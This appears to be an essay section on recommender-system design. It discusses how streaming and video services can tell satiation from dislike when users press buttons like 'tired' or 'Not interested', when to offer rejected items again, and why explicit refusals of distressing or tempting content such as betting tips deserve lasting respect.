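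TikTok also responds to its "Not Interested" button, which is in the Share menu and also appears when people press and hold a video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained automated accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's history to new accounts. Some copies skipped every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". The button usually reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did, although the accounts that used it had also watched the videos.

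These results don't show whether people press the button because of satiation or dislike. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported using "Not interested", and several used it to make a repetitive feed more varied. People misuse more specific labels too. In *Tired of this track not saving*, the Pandora listener cowboyy221 reports pressing "tired" instead of thumbs down for songs they don't like, and hearing them again the next day. One post can't show how common this is, but a service shouldn't treat every press of "tired" as proof of satiation.

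Even when people answer honestly, some causes can't be told apart. Guo and colleagues asked users why they rejected interests that Meta's system had inferred. In 41% of the rejections, people had viewed the content without being personally interested in it, and a smaller share were for transient interests. A "tired of this" button also can't distinguish satiation from wear-out, because the listener doesn't yet know whether their enjoyment will return.

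### Forecasting one's own satiation

A service could ask people how long to wait before playing a song again, but the answers would be unreliable. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a Changing Taste*, had people eat the same food and listen to the same piece of music every day for about a week. Beforehand, the participants predicted how their liking would change. Their predictions had little or no correlation with the changes they later reported.

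O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, found that people enjoy repeating an experience more than they expect to. Participants visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Those who repeated it enjoyed it more than the others predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. The gap was larger for more complex experiences, which left people more to discover. In further studies, participants gave something up to avoid repeats that would have been at least as enjoyable as the alternative.

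If everyone overestimates satiation, a service can bring songs back somewhat sooner than people ask. But if people's forecasts are unrelated to how much each of them will tire of a song, shortening every rest by the same amount won't help the service tell who needs a long one.

O'Brien mostly studied people repeating something for the first time, but someone who presses "tired" may have heard the song forty times. That person is probably right about how they feel today. So it makes more sense to ask people whether they have had too much of something than to ask when they will want it again, which the service can find out by offering it.

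### What a reply after a rest shows

Suppose a listener has been skipping a song, and the service doesn't know whether they are satiated with it, as with song A, or dislike it, as with song D. The service rests the song for four steps and then plays it. A listener who was satiated now keeps it 86% of the time, and one who dislikes it keeps it 27% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the earlier skips came from satiation:

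new odds = old odds × P(reply if satiated) / P(reply if disliked)

An acceptance multiplies the odds of satiation by 0.86 / 0.27, or about 3.2. A refusal multiplies them by 0.14 / 0.73, or about 0.19. If the probability of satiation starts at 50%, one acceptance raises it to 76%, and one refusal lowers it to 16%. Two acceptances, each after a full rest, raise even odds to about 10 to 1. One acceptance and one refusal leave the probability at 38%, so a refusal more than cancels an acceptance.

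The length of the rest matters, as the table shows for a listener who had been hearing song A at every step.

| Steps of rest | Chance of acceptance if satiated | An acceptance multiplies the odds by | A refusal multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 62% | 2.3 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 86% | 3.2 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 88% | 3.3 | 0.16 |

Without a rest before the second offer, neither an acceptance nor a refusal helps tell satiation from dislike. After even one step of rest, an acceptance is fairly good evidence of satiation, but a refusal is strong evidence of dislike only after a longer rest, when a listener who had merely been satiated would rarely refuse.

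These figures assume that the service has the right recovery rate for the listener. If recovery is four times slower than assumed, a rest of four steps has the effect of a rest of one. Two refusals should then lower the odds that the listener likes the song from even to about 1 to 4, but the service would calculate 1 to 27 and wrongly conclude that the listener dislikes it. One remedy is to make the second rest much longer than the first. Zvi and Kaminka's algorithm instead searches for each person's recovery time, but this takes hundreds of sessions.

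Inattention weakens the evidence from acceptances more than the evidence from refusals. Suppose that half the time nobody is paying attention, so the song plays to the end. A satiated listener then appears to accept it 93% of the time and one who dislikes it about 64% of the time, so an acceptance multiplies the odds of satiation over dislike by only 1.5. A refusal still multiplies them by 0.19, because only an attentive listener can skip. A service that requires a tap to start a song would avoid this problem.

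The starting odds can depend on which button the listener presses. If 80% of people who press "tired" are satiated and the other 20% dislike the song, the starting odds of satiation are 4 to 1. If the listener then refuses the song after its rest, the probability of satiation falls to 43%, and a second refusal lowers it to 13%. If only 5% of people who press "dislike" are satiated, accepting the song after its rest raises the probability to only 14%.

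### When another offer is worth making

Offering the song again costs the listener something if they dislike it. After four steps of rest, song A is worth 2.81 and the alternative, song B, is worth 1, so playing A gains 1.81. Playing D instead of B loses 1. If p is the probability of satiation, another offer is worthwhile on average when

p × 1.81 > (1 − p) × 1

which means that p must exceed 1 / 2.81, or about 0.36. After a press of "tired" and one refusal, the probability of 43% is still high enough for another try. After the second refusal, at 13%, it isn't.

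More generally, if an offer gains G when the person was satiated and loses L when they dislike the item, the threshold is L / (G + L). If the listener can skip the song after a few seconds, so that L is only 0.2, the threshold drops to about 10%. If they hate the song so much that L is 3, the threshold rises to 62%.

The threshold is also lower if the reply will affect later decisions. Suppose the service will have ten more chances to play the song after a rest, and will use them only if the listener accepts it this time. If the listener was satiated, the trial gains 1.81 now and, 86% of the time, leads to ten more gains of 1.81. If they dislike the song, the trial loses 1 now and, 27% of the time, leads to ten more losses of 1. The trial is worthwhile on average if the probability of satiation is above about 18%, half the earlier threshold. The threshold would be lower still if the service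 also learned from the ten later replies.

Without such trials, a fixed-value learner can stop playing a favourite for good, because it gets no new data on songs it doesn't play. But offering every rejected song again would be worse for many listeners. If a listener has rejected 300 songs and the service offers each one again every 30 days, they will hear ten rejected songs a day. Listeners would also have less reason to use the buttons, since rejecting a song would only delay its return.

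### When an unwanted offer does harm

Some unwanted offers do far more harm than a few minutes of a dull song. Someone whose parent recently died of an illness may find videos about it distressing, and someone trying to stop gambling may lose money after seeing a betting tip. If an unwanted offer loses 20 and a welcome one gains 1.81, the probability of satiation must exceed 92% for offering again to be worthwhile. If an unwanted offer loses 100, the threshold is 98%.

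A service can't safely collect that much evidence by making offers. Starting from even odds, two acceptances after a rest raise the odds only to 10 to 1, which is still too low when an unwanted offer loses 20. The service would also have had to risk the harm twice to get those acceptances.

An acceptance can also mislead the service. The calculation assumes that people usually refuse what they don't want, but someone trying to give up betting may watch a betting video because it tempts them. If they are as likely to watch it as someone who only wanted a break from the topic, the acceptance doesn't change the odds. The acceptance may even be a sign of the harm they were trying to avoid.

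TikTok's feed reacts strongly to such a return. In the last part of their experiment, Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts stop signalling disinterest and watch videos on the old topic again. Many of these accounts soon had feeds full of the topic, more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting. This response suits a person who had tired of cooking videos and now wants them back, but it makes quitting harder for someone who has given in to temptation once. The two people may have identical records up to that point, so TikTok would have to ask each of them whether they want the topic back.

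An explicit refusal should therefore outweigh a recovery that the service has only inferred. In the satiation equations, time raises the value of an item to a satiated person but doesn't make it more likely that the person had been satiated when they refused it. If the probability of dislike was 90% when someone refused a video, it is still 90% after six months without a new reply. But if people who dislike a video are 20 times as likely to say they dislike it as people who are satiated with it, an explicit statement of dislike divides the odds of satiation by 20. It would take three acceptances, each after a full rest, to cancel that out.

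Data from Kuaishou suggest that people who reject something explicitly often reject it again. The app sometimes showed people videos they had already flagged, and De Toni and colleagues' figures imply that people flagged about 70% of these again. They flagged only about 0.1% of the repeated videos they hadn't flagged before. The 70% may be too high, because the average viewing times for the first and second flags were almost identical, at 7.74 and 7.85 seconds, so some of the pairs could be duplicate records of one viewing. The researchers also don't report how much time passed before people saw the videos again, and it may have been too short for satiation to fade.

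The two errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. A listener who misses a favourite can search for it and play it, which gives the service evidence that they want it back. Someone who has just seen a distressing video can't undo that. This argument is weaker for systems without a search box, such as a home robot that suggests activities, because people may forget what they are no longer offered.

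Respecting a refusal takes more than blocking the exact item. In Meta's system, posts on a topic the user has suppressed can still get through. Guo and colleagues tested an added step that demotes posts similar to what the user had rejected. With this step, the share of rejected interests that reappeared was 12% lower on the same day and 24% lower after 28 days than with the existing filter alone. They don't report how often rejected interests reappeared in total.

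People may refuse something permanently by mistake or later change their minds, so they need a way to withdraw the refusal. YouTube lets users delete their "Not interested" feedback. For ordinary songs and videos, a service could also ask every few months whether the person wants a refused item back. But when content distresses someone or they are trying to give it up, asking would remind them of it. For such content, it would be better to keep a list of refusals in the settings, where the person can find it if they choose to look.
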